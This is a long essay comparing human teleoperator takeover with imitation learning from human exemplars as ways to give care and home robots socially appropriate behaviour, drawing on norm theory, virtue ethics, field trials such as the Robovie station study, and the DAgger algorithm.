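# Human Takeover and Imitation of Human Exemplars as Ways to Give Robots Socially Appropriate Behaviour

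## Social norms, virtue and the two proposals

A robot that works among people needs social skills as well as mechanical ones. It has to greet people at the right moment, wait its turn, respect rank and privacy, and leave people alone when they want to be left alone. Researchers call this social appropriateness and have found it hard to define. *Social appropriateness in HMI*, a paper on human-machine interaction, attributes the difficulty to the number of separate things it depends on. There are two broad proposals for giving a robot such behaviour. One is to let a human operator take control of the robot when a situation turns social. The other is to train the robot on records of what people do.

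Suppose a care home uses a robot to serve afternoon tea. Its designers have programmed it to knock to warn the resident, enter, put the cup on the bedside table, wish her a good afternoon and leave. This short routine works well on most days. Then one afternoon the robot knocks, detects no refusal, opens the door and finds the resident in tears, with a visitor sitting beside her. The routine doesn't cover this situation, and if the robot continues, it will move between the two people and interrupt a painful moment to serve tea.

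As the door opened, a tactful carer would notice whether the knock had stopped the conversation, and whether the visitor looked relieved at the interruption or wanted another minute. The visitor might be comforting the resident, but he might also be the reason she is crying, and a carer who suspected that would not slip away. She might remember that the resident's sister died last week, that the resident hates anyone to see her cry, or that she is due a tablet with her tea. She would see that there are two people in the room and only one cup on the tray. Depending on what she noticed, the right response might be to withdraw without a word, leave the tray by the door, come back with a second cup, ask, or fetch a nurse.

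### Norms, customs and etiquette

A social norm, such as knocking before entering, is an expectation shared in a group about what people should do in a kind of situation. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines a norm more exactly, with robots in mind, as an instruction to do (or not to do) action A in context C that enough people in the community follow and enough of them demand of each other. The demand separates norms from mere regularities. Putting milk in coffee is only a widespread preference, because people don't require it of each other, whereas queueing for the coffee is a norm because they do.

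The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri starts instead from what each person believes about the others. Bicchieri (2016), in *Diagnosing Norms*, defines a social norm as a rule that people prefer to follow on two conditions: they believe that most of the people who matter to them follow it, and they believe that most of those people think they ought to. A custom, in her sense, needs neither belief. People put up umbrellas because they want to stay dry, and they would go on doing so if everyone else stopped. (Everyday English uses "custom" more loosely, for any settled practice of a group, norms included.)

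This difference matters to a machine that learns by watching, because the behaviour alone does not reveal it. Using umbrellas and queuing are both regular behaviours, but people will object only if the robot fails to queue. A norm can also affect behaviour when nobody visibly follows it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) recounts an anthropologist's report that the Ik, in a time of starvation, took to hunting alone so that they would not have to share their catch. A camera would have recorded the solitary hunting but not the norm of sharing that explained it.

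Etiquette is the part of this that concerns courtesy and ceremony, such as how to address an older person, who speaks first and what to wear to a funeral. It differs between groups and settings. Bicchieri classes rules of etiquette with traffic signals and languages, as practices that people keep up to coordinate with each other. That seems right for the placing of forks, but it fits less well when a carer barges in on a weeping woman, because the carer's colleagues would reproach her and think they were entitled to. Karen Stohr's book *On Manners* argues that the rules of etiquette are conventional but get their authority from the moral principles of respect and consideration, which they are the established means of expressing. Van Norden (2016), in *Principles, Virtues, or Detachment?*, largely agrees with her that etiquette has a moral basis. Stohr (2018), in *The Etiquette of Eating*,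 extends the argument to dinner parties. On this view, the tea robot's knock matters because it expresses respect for the resident's privacy, so a robot that knocks and then serves regardless follows the etiquette but defeats its purpose.

### Why a list of rules runs out

The obvious fix, a rule that the robot should withdraw if the resident is crying, doesn't suit every case. One resident has cried easily since her stroke and would like her tea. Another is crying because of what the visitor has just said to her. Each case needs a further rule, with its own exceptions.

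There is some evidence that norms are this specific. Malle and colleagues asked people what one ought to do in various everyday scenes, such as a board room or a jogging path, and 95% of the norms they named applied to only one scene. The researchers describe this as initial research, and the figure must depend on how one words a norm ("keep your voice down" covers more places than "be quiet in the library"). Still, it suggests that a few general rules will not be enough. The researchers list the place, the time, the kind of event, who is present and in what role, and the agent's own role among the things that make up a context. In the care home, the room, the hour and the robot's job are the same as on any other afternoon, but a visitor is there and someone is crying, which is enough to change what the robot should do.

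Norms also vary in strength. In English, actions can be suggested or required, frowned upon or forbidden. Malle and colleagues propose to write a norm as D(A, C), a number for action A in context C, where 0 means prohibited, 0.5 optional and 1 prescribed. A confidence interval around the number reflects how prevalent the norm is. For the tea robot, one might put D(enter, resident alone and reading) at 0.8 and D(enter, resident in tears with a visitor) at 0.2. The notation is useful because a machine can compare the numbers when two norms conflict. But somebody has to supply a number for every action in every context, and people do not agree very closely on what the norms are. For the eight norms that people named most often for a scene, agreement ranged from 94% down to 21%.

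Social norms also have exceptions that nobody states. In an example from Bicchieri, someone pays the first person in a cinema queue to let him in ahead of her. Bicchieri's students are outraged, because everyone behind now waits longer. If the last person in the queue instead pays the first to swap places, nobody else loses anything, and although many people dislike the deal, they usually feel they have no right to complain. A designer who wrote the rule "do not jump the queue" would probably not have thought to separate these cases, though most people who queue can do so at once.

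People can do this because they seldom learned the norm as a sentence. A law states when it applies and to whom. Bicchieri (2014) observes in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* that social norms are often unspoken and much less specific. People encounter similar situations, come to treat them as typical, and apply the norm by default to the next one that resembles them. They learn what to say at a funeral in this way. A robot with a written rule has no such set of cases to draw on. Malle and colleagues point out that even a robot given "if C, then A" must still recognise the instances of C and choose the particular form of A. For example, "Withdraw if the resident is upset" does not specify what counts as upset, or whether to withdraw silently or with an apology.

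Written rules are still useful, because a nursing-home robot meets far fewer contexts than a person does. Malle and colleagues think the safest design starts with norms chosen for the robot's role and lets it learn the rest, but the norms it has to learn are the difficult part.

### Takeover and learning from people

The first proposal leaves the hard cases to a person. In teleoperation, a person controls a robot from a distance, seeing through its sensors and choosing its actions. A takeover happens when that person replaces the robot's own choice with theirs. In the care home, the robot would stop at the open door and alert an operator in another room, who would look at the picture, apologise quietly through the loudspeaker and back the robot out. Nobody has to define tact for the robot, because the operator already has it. This requires an operator who is available and responds quickly,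 and a reliable way to detect that a situation has become social before the robot makes a mistake.

The second proposal changes the robot's policy, which is the rule by which it picks an action in each situation. Somebody wrote the policy "Knock, enter, serve" by hand, but most policies of interest here are learned. Engineers collect records of what people did in many situations and train the robot to act similarly. These people might be the robot's own operators, ordinary staff and visitors, or moral exemplars, who are people whom others admire for their good character and take as models. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski's theory, exemplarism, goes further and holds that moral terms get their meaning by pointing at such people. Children also learn by watching, and Malle and colleagues report that they readily infer norms from other people's behaviour from the age of two or three.

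The two proposals are easy to combine. Each takeover can leave a record of what the sensors registered and what the operator then did. With enough of these records, engineers can train a policy to predict the operator's action, so that the robot can back out unaided the next time it opens the door on a similar scene. Engineers can also use the takeovers to see where the old policy was failing. However, the records may not include the operator's reasons. If she withdrew the robot because she knew about the sister's death, the data contain only a crying woman and a retreating robot, and a policy trained on them may retreat from every crying woman.

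### Virtue and practical wisdom

Some writers on manners want more from an agent than the right movements, and they usually describe what they want as virtue. A virtue, such as kindness or honesty, is a stable disposition to act, feel and choose well in some area of life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* contrasts a virtue with a habit such as being a tea-drinker, because a virtue is deeply entrenched and shapes what a person notices and expects as well as what she does. The kind carer at the door is already exercising her kindness when she sees that there are two people and one cup.

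Aristotle called the ability to see what a particular situation calls for *phronesis*, or practical wisdom. He compared good judgement to a flexible ruler that bends to fit what it measures. Stohr holds that good manners take practical wisdom because politeness is far more complicated than following a list of etiquette rules. Van Norden quotes her with approval and illustrates such wisdom with the comedian David Spade, who set out for the funeral of his best friend, Chris Farley, but turned back at the airport gate because he did not think he could bear it. Van Norden thinks that asking which universal rule Spade broke is mistaken and cruel. A good friend would have used what they knew of Spade to advise him. They would have encouraged him to board the plane and perhaps offered to go too. If that failed, they might have suggested visiting the grave later or holding a small memorial at home.

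Confucian writers faced the same problem with ritual. Their word *li* covers both formal ceremonies, such as funerals and sacrifices, and everyday decorum. The rules of *li* were extensive, and the early Confucians disliked departures from them. But they accepted that a person would meet situations where he did not know the relevant rule, where more than one seemed to apply, or where none existed (Sarkissian, 2014, *Ritual and Rightness in the Analects*). For these situations they had a further concept, *yi*, or rightness, and they looked to the *junzi*, the exemplary person, to act rightly.

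Scholars disagree about how the *junzi* manages this. Some point to reasoning by analogy, in which one asks what one would not want done to oneself. Others think that long practice of ritual produces an intuitive sense of what is fitting. The second reading is more encouraging for anyone hoping to train a robot on examples, because on that reading judgement grows out of practice. Sarkissian also describes early moral education as largely imitation and rote, with strict compliance coming before understanding. The process was slow, however. In the *Analects*, Confucius sets his heart on learning at fifteen, and only at seventy can he follow his desires without transgressing the norms. Olberding (2016), in *Etiquette*, presents Confucian etiquette as a training of perception and feeling. The robot at the door with its tray plainly needs the perception, but it is less clear whether it needs the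 feeling.

### Three aims

The answer depends on what one wants from the robot. One might want it not to offend, to act as a good person would, or to be good itself, and these three aims are easy to confuse.

Not offending is the most modest of these. A robot that withdrew at every sign of emotion would seldom offend anybody, but it might leave a resident to cry alone all afternoon. The Confucians called people like this "village worthies", who break no prohibition and have no wish to be better. Van Norden notes that Confucius preferred students who aimed high and were occasionally hypocritical.

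Acting as a good person would is harder, and it sometimes means giving offence. If the visitor is bullying the resident for money, a good carer stays in the room, even though the visitor will mind. A whole group can also expect the wrong thing of its members. Child marriage is one of Bicchieri's main examples of a practice that social pressure keeps going. On a smaller scale, the staff of a care home may have got into the habit of talking over residents as if they weren't there, and a robot that fitted in perfectly would do the same, failing at the second aim because it achieved the first.

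Being good is a matter of character. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* gives the example of a person who is kind throughout her life and in all sorts of situations because that is her character, not because she wants favours. Aristotle set conditions on the agent as well as on the act, and a story in the *Analects* makes a similar point. A student asks Confucius whether one year of mourning for one's parents would be enough instead of the traditional three. Confucius replies that if he would feel at ease stopping after one, he should stop. Sarkissian takes this to mean that the ritual is meaningless without the feeling. By that standard, a robot that backed out of the room with perfect tact would show only the outward form of consideration.

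Many people would be satisfied if the resident gets her privacy, and later her tea. For them, the robot's conduct is enough, and its character, if it could have one, is irrelevant. Those who insist on virtue think that copying leaves out what makes the conduct worth having. People who agree that conduct is enough can still disagree about whose conduct to copy. A hurried night shift, a paid operator and the most admired nurse in the building would each handle the tea differently, and according to *Social appropriateness in HMI* it remains unclear whether findings about what is appropriate between humans apply to machines at all. Copied conduct also may not carry over to new cases. However good the exemplar, the records cover a limited number of afternoons, and the robot will eventually face a situation they do not include.

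## The case for letting human operators take over

A human operator can deal with situations that the recorded data doesn't include. When the tea robot opens the door and finds the resident weeping, the operator watching through its camera may never have seen that room before, but she has encountered grief and embarrassment elsewhere and can work out what to do from that. Because she needs no training data, the robot can use her judgement from its first day at work, when a learned policy would be at its worst.

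The operator is also answerable for what she does. If she sends the robot in and makes things worse, the resident's family can ask who made that decision and why, and the home's manager can apologise or take her off the job, as they could with any other carer. She can also break a rule of etiquette for a good reason, for instance by keeping the robot in the room when she suspects the visitor of bullying. Any kindness in the act is hers, so the case for human takeover does not depend on whether a machine can be kind.

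All this assumes that the operator can still use good judgement when she sees the situation through a camera and acts over a network through a robot's body. How well she can do this depends largely on how she controls the robot and how soon she takes over.

### How an operator controls the robot

The fullest form of takeover is complete remote control. The operator wears a virtual-reality headset that shows the robot's camera feed, and the robot's arms follow the controllers in her hands. She decides everything, down to how wide the door opens. This lets her use her tact most fully, but steering takes all her attention, so every robot in use needs its own operator.

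In a lighter form of takeover, a person chooses what the robot does and the robot handles the movements. Shiomi, Sakamoto and colleagues (2011) tested this with passengers in Japan in *Field Trial of a Networked Robot at a Train Station*. Their robot, Robovie, was a wheeled humanoid 120 centimetres tall that greeted people, offered children a hug and gave directions to 38 nearby places. The operator picked from an on-screen list of behaviours, such as offering directions, explaining a particular destination or saying goodbye. The software then carried out the behaviour, using the visitor's position to work out where to point. The operator could also set the wheel speed and the joints by hand, but rarely did because it took so much input and time.

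For the tea robot, the list might offer "withdraw silently", "apologise and withdraw" and "ask whether to come back later". Choosing one takes a second or two. But the operator can choose only what is on the list, so if it has no entry for fetching a second cup, the robot can't bring the visitor one. A menu therefore has some of the same problems as written rules, because a designer still has to foresee the responses, even though a person now recognises the situation.

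A menu leaves the operator free much of the time, so one person can supervise several robots. *Simultaneous teleoperation of multiple social robots* (2008) describes the first such system for social robots, in which one operator handled up to four robots, all talking with people. The operator controlled one robot at a time and monitored the others. In *Field trial for simultaneous teleoperation of mobile social robots* (2009), Glas, Kanda and colleagues used a shopping arcade to test four robots that moved around as well as talked. Someone who has just asked a question wants an immediate answer, whereas a lost robot can usually wait. Glas and colleagues combined the demands of talking and moving in one priority model for the operator's attention.

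### What triggers a takeover

An operator may take over because the robot calls for help, because someone asks for a person, or because the operator is already watching and sees trouble.

Robovie called the operator itself. Some of the triggers were mechanical, such as an overloaded motor or a touch sensor that stayed pressed for more than five seconds. Others were phrases that its speech recogniser detected, such as "I don't understand" and "That's not right". But Shiomi and colleagues found that most people who get a wrong answer leave without complaining, so they added rules about the course of the conversation. Robovie called the operator if it had offered directions twice and heard nothing, if it had gone through more than ten behaviours without getting to directions, or if it had offered directions three or more times in a row.

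Users can request an operator well ahead of time. 1X, which makes a home humanoid called NEO, offers owners a "Scheduled Expert Mode", in which an employee remotely supervises the robot at an agreed hour while it does a chore it doesn't know. This suits chores like laundry, but it is less useful for social difficulties, because owners can't predict when, for example, someone will receive bad news.

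Tau Robotics, a San Francisco company that sends humanoids out to clean homes, has human operators watch the robots. In CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*, its chief executive, Alexander Koch, says the operators step in when a robot gets stuck and make sure that people and robots do not get too close to each other. If anything goes wrong, the operator can put the robot into a safety mode, in which it lies down on the floor. This is sensible in a kitchen but would seem disrespectful at a bedside.

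A watching operator may notice that someone is crying, but a robot that decides for itself when to call the operator may not, and this is the weak point of the arrangement. Robovie's rules detect when a conversation has broken down, but a robot may be tactless without any sign of breakdown. Nothing in the tea robot's routine treats tears as a reason for doubt, so it can put the cup down without calling for help. A similar problem occurred at the station. Robovie called the operator as intended when its speech recogniser failed to recognise anything, but when the recogniser mistook one word for another, Robovie gave the wrong directions and did not call.

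A designer can guard against this with crude rules, such as calling the operator whenever a second person is in the room. Most of those calls will be unnecessary, and each one takes up an operator's time.

### What happened at the station

The trial lasted six days. Robovie worked alone for some of the time and could call an operator for the rest. The operator had received a little over two hours of training and did not follow a conversation until Robovie called. The researchers balanced the order of the time slots so that neither arrangement got all the busy periods. Robovie dealt with 77 people when working alone and 91 when an operator was available. The researchers counted a visitor as successfully guided if the robot gave at least one correct set of directions.

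Robovie guided 29.9% of its visitors on its own and 68.1% when it could call on an operator. Visitors also rated the operator-assisted robot as more natural, easier to understand and better at understanding them, but their safety ratings did not differ.

These differences are large, but much of the operator's contribution was hearing what people said. The speech recogniser scored above 90% in the laboratory but got only 334 of 1,571 utterances right in the station. Speech recognition has improved enormously since then, and a robot built today would close much of the gap without an operator. The trial is therefore weaker evidence about tact than it appears from the headline figures.

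The study does offer some evidence about tact, because the passengers behaved in ways the designers had not planned for. They asked the way to vending machines a few metres off, apparently to see what the robot could do. Some stayed after getting their directions and asked for more. Several families talked to it at once, and some parents told their children to take turns. Shy children stood silently in front of it for more than ten seconds while their parents urged them on, and the operator might then have the robot patiently offer directions again. Robovie sometimes failed in such situations on its own, while an operator with two hours' training could improvise.

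In the study by Shiomi and colleagues, the operator controlled Robovie for 57% of the time that people were interacting with it (11,527 of 20,078 seconds). The study reports a figure of only 25% because it also counts the long stretches when nobody was there. The researchers had tried to keep the operator's share low, and they expected that more operating time would have raised the success rate further.

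The same laboratory applied the idea to advertising. In *Recommendation effects of a social robot for advertisement-use context*, Shiomi, Shinozawa and colleagues (2013) ran two field trials of a coupon-giving robot in a shopping mall. An operator again had partial control because speech is hard to recognise in a real public place.

### Delay and the narrow view

Tact depends on timing. An apology is polite at the moment the door opens, but fifteen seconds later it is another interruption. In a takeover, those seconds pass while the robot detects the trouble, the operator turns to it and works out what is going on, and the command travels back.

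At the station, the slow step was detecting that Robovie needed the operator. The researchers counted 85 occasions when it did, either because a visitor had asked for directions twice or because one had looked at the robot in silence for ten seconds after it spoke. Robovie called the operator within ten seconds on 32 of these, within twenty on 61, and before the conversation ended on 72. On the other 13 it never called. Most of the failures that still occurred with an operator available came from visitors who gave up before the operator took over, and some who stayed complained about the wait. The researchers suggest that the robot fill the wait with a word like the Japanese "etto", roughly "well...". This would probably work for directions. For the tea robot, it would be better to call the operator after knocking and before opening the door, so that the robot waits in the corridor.

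The operator also sees less than a person in the room would. In *A Teleoperation Approach for Mobile Social Robots Incorporating Automatic Gaze Control*, Mora, Glas and colleagues (2013) point out that an operator of a social robot has to read people's faces and other unspoken signals, and also understand the surroundings. If the operator turns the robot's head to look for the tea table, the robot rudely looks away from the person speaking to it. Mora and colleagues therefore automated the robot's gaze and gave the operator a three-dimensional view of the space.

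Robovie's operator could follow events fairly easily, with six ceiling cameras, the robot's microphone and no noticeable lag in either. When the robot is in a private home, the operator usually has only the robot's own sensors. Tau's operators see through cameras on the robot's head and wrists, but the company has disabled the microphones for privacy. KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city* reports that the operator can talk to the customer through a speaker but cannot hear the reply. Disabling the microphones seems reasonable for a cleaning service, but an operator who can't hear would miss a sob from the next room or a customer saying "not now".

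### One operator and twenty robots

Sharing operators among robots makes takeover affordable but can delay their help. Suppose a care company runs 20 robots, each of which needs a person 5% of the time, independently of the others. On average, one robot needs help at any given moment. A single operator could meet that average demand, but robots would have to wait whenever two or more needed help at once.

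However, the robots do not need help at evenly spaced times. The chance that exactly k robots need help at a given moment is C(20, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(20−k), where C(20, k) is the number of ways to pick k robots out of 20. This comes to 36% for no robots, 38% for one and 19% for two. So more than one robot needs help about 26% of the time, and more than two about 8%.

The odds are worse for the person the tea robot is serving. If that robot needs help now, the chance that at least one of the other 19 needs it too is 1 − 0.95^19, or 62%. This is higher than 26% because it excludes the times when no robot needs help.

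| Operators on duty | Moments when some robot has to wait | Share of the needed help that no operator is free to give |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 36% |
| 2 | 8% | 9% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 1.9% |

The table understates the company's problem because it leaves out the later demand from robots that are kept waiting. In practice, a waiting robot will still need help a minute later, and its resident may be more upset by then. Three operators nearly solve the problem, but each of them is then idle about two-thirds of the time.

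Five per cent is also a low estimate. If each robot needed help 25% of the time, as Robovie did over the whole trial, four robots would be enough to give the same 26% chance that more than one needs help at once. If all four had visitors, and each needed the operator 57% of the time, the chance would be 79%.

The most doubtful assumption is that robots need help independently of one another, because their problems often coincide. A network fault stops every robot in the building, and a bad software update makes them all fail in the same way. Many rooms fill at once at mealtimes, during visiting hours and after news that a resident has died. Suppose each robot needs help 2% of the time during nine-tenths of the period and 32% of the time during the remaining tenth. The average is still 5%. But in the bad tenth, two operators face an average of six robots needing help, and over the whole period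 the share of needed help that they are not free to give rises from 9% to about 45%. The shortage also comes when people are most distressed and most need tact, so a company that plans its staffing from the average will have too few operators at those times.

Robots can reduce this problem by delaying a visit that isn't urgent, such as one for tea, when the operators are busy. The priority model from the shopping arcade also helps by putting a person in mid-conversation ahead of a robot that is lost. *How many social robots can one operator control?* (Zheng, Glas and colleagues, 2011) proposes customer satisfaction as an important measure of how well such a team works. That seems right, because a robot that stands silent for twenty seconds may still complete its task, and counting only completed tasks would miss the rudeness.

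### Home humanoids in 2026

Remotely operated humanoids are now on sale to households. In *NEO Home Robot*, Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) announced NEO in October 2025 at $20,000, or $499 a month, and promised the first deliveries for 2026. They said owners could schedule a "1X Expert" for any chore NEO did not know. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried the robot that month, an employee in a headset steered it through every task, according to Merritt (2026), in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*.

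A year later, NEO still used a human operator. Contrary Research's *1X* reports that 1X has begun its first consumer deployments. Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (October 2026), a Russian magazine article, describes NEO as on sale but controlled by an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset. 1X's own website describes the robot as autonomous by default, with the expert helping with chores it hasn't yet learned.

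Tau sells cleaning visits by a robot that it continues to own. It launched an invitation-only pilot in San Francisco in late July 2026, open to 1,000 households at $30 an hour. The company has eight humanoids and uses most of them for development. One trained operator controls the robot throughout each visit, jointly with the company's AI. Koch told CBS News that the robot cannot climb stairs or determine where to vacuum, so people mostly direct where it vacuums. PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco* reports that the robots do not handle medication or cash and that an adult has to stay at home for the whole visit.

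Human and robot have swapped tasks since the station trial, in which Robovie moved by itself but relied on a person to understand speech. NEO converses through a built-in language model and needs a person to control its hands. These services show that people will let a remotely operated robot into their homes, and that a company can provide the operators on a small scale. They have produced little evidence about tact, because the operators are there to find dirt and work the grippers, and at Tau the customer stays in the house to deal with anything else.

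Both companies also want their robots to work without operators. Koch expects to phase the technicians out around 2028 or 2029. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, thinks effective home robots are another decade away. Autonomy is improving quickly. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) cites results from the robot maker Figure. Figure's newest model succeeded in 56% of its attempts in thirty unfamiliar homes, compared with 9% for the same model without pretraining on videos of people. Figure counted an attempt as failed if a person had to step in for safety.

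Some people in the field would keep the operator. The Robot Report advises 1X to present NEO as a body for remote workers in places such as eldercare facilities, with the operators providing "the brains". haoruxue (2025), in *Teleoperation-as-a-Service (TaaS)*, likewise imagines customers paying for someone to operate or supervise a robot that does chores in their home. This plan is more interesting for anyone who cares about tact, because a company that phases out its operators as soon as the robot can vacuum unaided also loses their social judgement. But it is expensive. Tau's $30 an hour has to cover both an operator's time and a machine that costs $50,000 to make.

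### Deception, privacy and blame

Failing to mention the operator deceives the person in front of the robot. This is called Wizard-of-Oz control, and researchers often use it to find out how people would treat a robot more capable than any researchers can build. The station trial came close to this, because posters told passengers about the recording but the team did not tell them about the operator.

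Shiomi and colleagues defend this by citing an earlier experiment by Yamaoka and colleagues, in which two-thirds of the participants felt they were interacting with the robot itself even when they knew about an operator, and enjoyed it just as much. They conclude that disclosure would not have changed much, but if so, there was little reason to withhold it. They do accept that visitors must know about the operator when a service involves personal information. The weeping resident is surely such a case, because she hates anyone to see her cry. She might not mind a machine at the door, but she would mind a stranger watching through it.

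IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, adds that not knowing who or what controls a robot can create an unexpected imbalance of power in the encounter.

Companies can address this by disclosing that a person is operating the robot, and both home companies do tell their customers. Advertising is less clear. Token Runner looked at ten robot makers' videos in October 2026 and found that three stated the robot was autonomous, five did not say, and none said that a person was steering. Other people in the house may also not know. The resident's visitor, for example, has not booked the service or read its terms. In the Journal's test of NEO, a voice explained, "I am a remote operator in a different room in the building." A robot could say something similar at the bedroom door, though this would be one more interruption for the two people inside.

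Letting strangers see into a home is a problem even when everyone knows about it. Tau shows the live picture to one operator, but supervisors and support staff can look at the recording after a complaint or a fault, and so can the engineering team and outside contractors who store and process the data. The company does not blur faces, and it trains its models on the footage as recorded. It keeps the robots out of bedrooms and bathrooms unless the customer opts in, lets customers mark other rooms or objects as off limits, and says it never uses facial recognition. Customers can have footage deleted, but Tau cannot remove its influence from a model already trained on it.

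In Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*, 1X's founder, Bernt Børnich, describes a "social contract" in which the more data the owner gives up, the more useful the robot can be. Owners can close off parts of the home, and 1X can potentially blur people in the picture.

These protections work well for chores such as loading a dishwasher, but a tactful operator needs the facial expressions that blurring hides and the tone of voice that a disabled microphone cuts off. To judge whether a visitor is comforting the resident or frightening her, the operator has to see and hear them both, and the resident has to put up with that. A possible compromise is to keep the picture blurred and the sound off until a trigger fires, and to tell the people in the room when the operator can see and hear them clearly. This would limit how much the operator sees,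 but she would still see the most private moments of the day.

Human takeover is meant to keep someone answerable for what the robot does, but in practice it may be unclear who that is. Suppose the robot falls on the visitor while backing out. Goldberg warns that humanoids are heavy, can fall, and may thrash about as they get up. The operator chose to back out, the maker's software controlled the robot's balance, and the care home decided that one operator could cover 20 robots. The operator is the easiest person to blame because she was the last to touch the controls. But if the robot alerted her late and sent a poor picture, she may have had no good option left, and the people who designed the trigger and set the staffing would deserve more of the blame.

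A log of who or what controlled each movement would settle some of this. Tau already keeps a record of each job for seven years, including anything that went wrong. KQED reports that the sponsor of a proposed county permit scheme for commercial humanoids hopes its data would help officials judge the safety risks. A care home would still have to decide in advance how to divide the blame, by writing down which decisions the operator is responsible for and which are the responsibility of the maker and the home.

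### Tired operators and lost lessons

Operators also get tired. Watching a robot work without mistakes for three hours is dull, and an operator whose attention has drifted is a poor safeguard when something difficult happens. Steering through a headset is tiring in a different way. Shorter shifts help with both problems but have drawbacks.

The station's solution was to let the operator ignore the robot until it called. This spares her the boredom, but she arrives not knowing what has just happened. The visitor may have already explained himself politely to the robot twice, and she has to ask him to do it again. An operator who had been watching would know that. In a care home, she would also remember from last week that a resident's sister was ill. The home could assign each operator to the same few residents so that she gets to know them, but operators' spare time is harder to share across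 small groups than within a large one, so residents would wait longer.

The last objection is that the robot learns nothing from takeover alone. After an operator has handled the weeping resident well, the robot is as tactless as before the next day. This may be acceptable in a home that always has an operator, just as a telephone doesn't need to learn to hold a conversation. But the cost of operators never falls, and the robot returns to its old routine whenever the network fails.

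The reply is to record the takeovers, and both companies do. 1X presents its expert sessions as a way of helping NEO learn. According to The Gadgeteer (2026), Tau logs the video, depth data and every motion input the operator sends, and uses them to train its AI. Shiomi and colleagues had already suggested that a station operator's decisions, stored with the sensor readings, would be powerful training data. In the trial itself they used a slower method. When passengers kept asking for the vending machines, someone wrote a new behaviour for Robovie by hand during the experiment.

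## The case for learning from operators' demonstrations and corrections

If engineers can train a policy on records of takeovers, the way one operator handled the crying resident can guide the robot on nights when no operator is free.

Learning from operators is a form of learning from demonstration. It is convenient because operators act through the robot's own body and see through its camera, so the recordings already match what the robot can do and see. Someone would have to translate a human carer's movements into the robot's, since a carer has two hands and can sit on the edge of the bed. Operators can also keep teaching once the robot acts for itself, because each time they reject or replace an action it has proposed or begun, the correction becomes training data.

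### Behavioural cloning

The simplest way to use the records is behavioural cloning, which means training a model to predict the operator's action from the situation. Engineers cut the recordings into short steps, each pairing a situation (the camera picture, the distance to the nearest person, the time since anyone spoke) with the action the operator chose. They adjust the model until its predictions match her choices as often as possible, and then have the robot carry out the predicted actions. They don't have to write a rule about tears or define a successful visit.

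The weakness is that the operator's own actions led to the recorded situations, so they are the ones a skilled person gets into. Suppose the operator always stopped the tea robot well short of the bed, and nobody in the records ever leaned away. If the clone stops slightly too close and the resident leans away, it has little data to guide its response and may do something worse, such as pushing the cup towards her.

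Robots that only handle objects have the same problem. In its announcement *π*0.6* (2025), Physical Intelligence, a company that trains general-purpose robot models, gives the example of a gripper that lands in slightly the wrong spot. The robot is then in a situation unlike those in its training data, where it is more likely to make a bigger mistake. In the company's experience, it is fairly easy to get a robot to succeed half the time through imitation alone, but very hard to get it to succeed every time.

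### How small errors compound

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on how much damage these errors can do. Suppose a visit has T steps, and each step costs between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). Suppose also that the clone disagrees with the operator in a fraction e of the situations from her own visits. Then:

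clone's expected cost ≤ operator's expected cost + T²e

Over T steps on the operator's path, the clone would make Te mistakes on average. Any of these can take it off that path, and in the worst case it never returns and incurs the maximum penalty at every remaining step, for a total of at most T. Multiplying Te by T gives T²e.

For a visit of 50 steps and an error rate of 1%, the extra cost is at most 50² × 0.01 = 25, or half of the worst possible total. A policy can do this badly if it has an even chance of getting the first step wrong, makes no mistakes after a correct start, and can't recover from a wrong one. Its error rate averaged over the 50 steps is 1%, yet it completely spoils half the visits. The tea robot is close to this case because its most important decision comes at the door.

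25 is an upper bound, and most policies will do better. If the risk is 1% at every step and the first mistake ruins every later step, the expected cost is about 11. If the robot can recover from some of its mistakes, the expected cost is even lower.

Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), is to train the policy on the situations its own actions lead to. The operator controls the robot at first, and the engineers train a policy on the records. That policy then controls the robot while the operator marks what she would have done in each situation it reaches. The engineers add her answers to the old records, train a new policy on all of them, and repeat the process.

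After enough rounds, at least one of the policies has an extra cost of at most about uTe, plus a constant that does not grow with T. Here e is the error rate in the situations the learned policies reach. It may be higher than the clone's error rate because those situations are stranger. u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

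With the same figures as before, and leaving out the constant, uTe is 0.5 × u. If a wrong action does as much harm as one bad step, the bound is 0.5, compared with 25 for cloning. If it does as much harm as five bad steps, the bound is 2.5. But if one wrong action can spoil a whole visit even with an expert taking over, u is 50 and the bound is 25, the same as for cloning.

So the benefit depends on how easily the mistakes can be undone. A robot that has rolled too close to the bed can back away with no lasting offence, but an operator can't undo the harm if it has told a visitor something private about the resident's health.

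Ross and colleagues compared plain cloning with DAgger in a kart-racing video game, where a person demonstrated the steering on a track that floats in space. With plain cloning, the kart kept falling off however many laps the person drove, because the laps were all very similar and none included a recovery from a bad position. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after five training rounds of about one lap each, and never after fifteen.

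In a second game, the clone often left Mario stuck against an obstacle. The expert, here a planning program, always jumped well before reaching one, so its records contained no examples of getting unstuck.

### A robot that learned from its hidden operator

A system trained to imitate a person may have much more room for error when playing with a child than when driving a kart on a floating track. In *Learning from the Wizard*, Knox, Spaulding and Breazeal (2016) at MIT trained a robot to play with children, using records of Wizard-of-Oz control in which the children did not know that a person was operating the robot. According to the paper, an earlier robot that learned in a similar way could complete simple tasks alone, but its developers considered its communication and coordination with people unsuccessful.

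Each child, aged four to eight, sat across from a small expressive robot with a tablet between them, and they mixed colours in a picture of a birdbath. The robot had 30 possible actions. Fifteen were emotional exclamations with matching movements, five made it lean over and do something in the app, nine were prompts (such as asking for red or telling the child to take a turn), and one was to do nothing.

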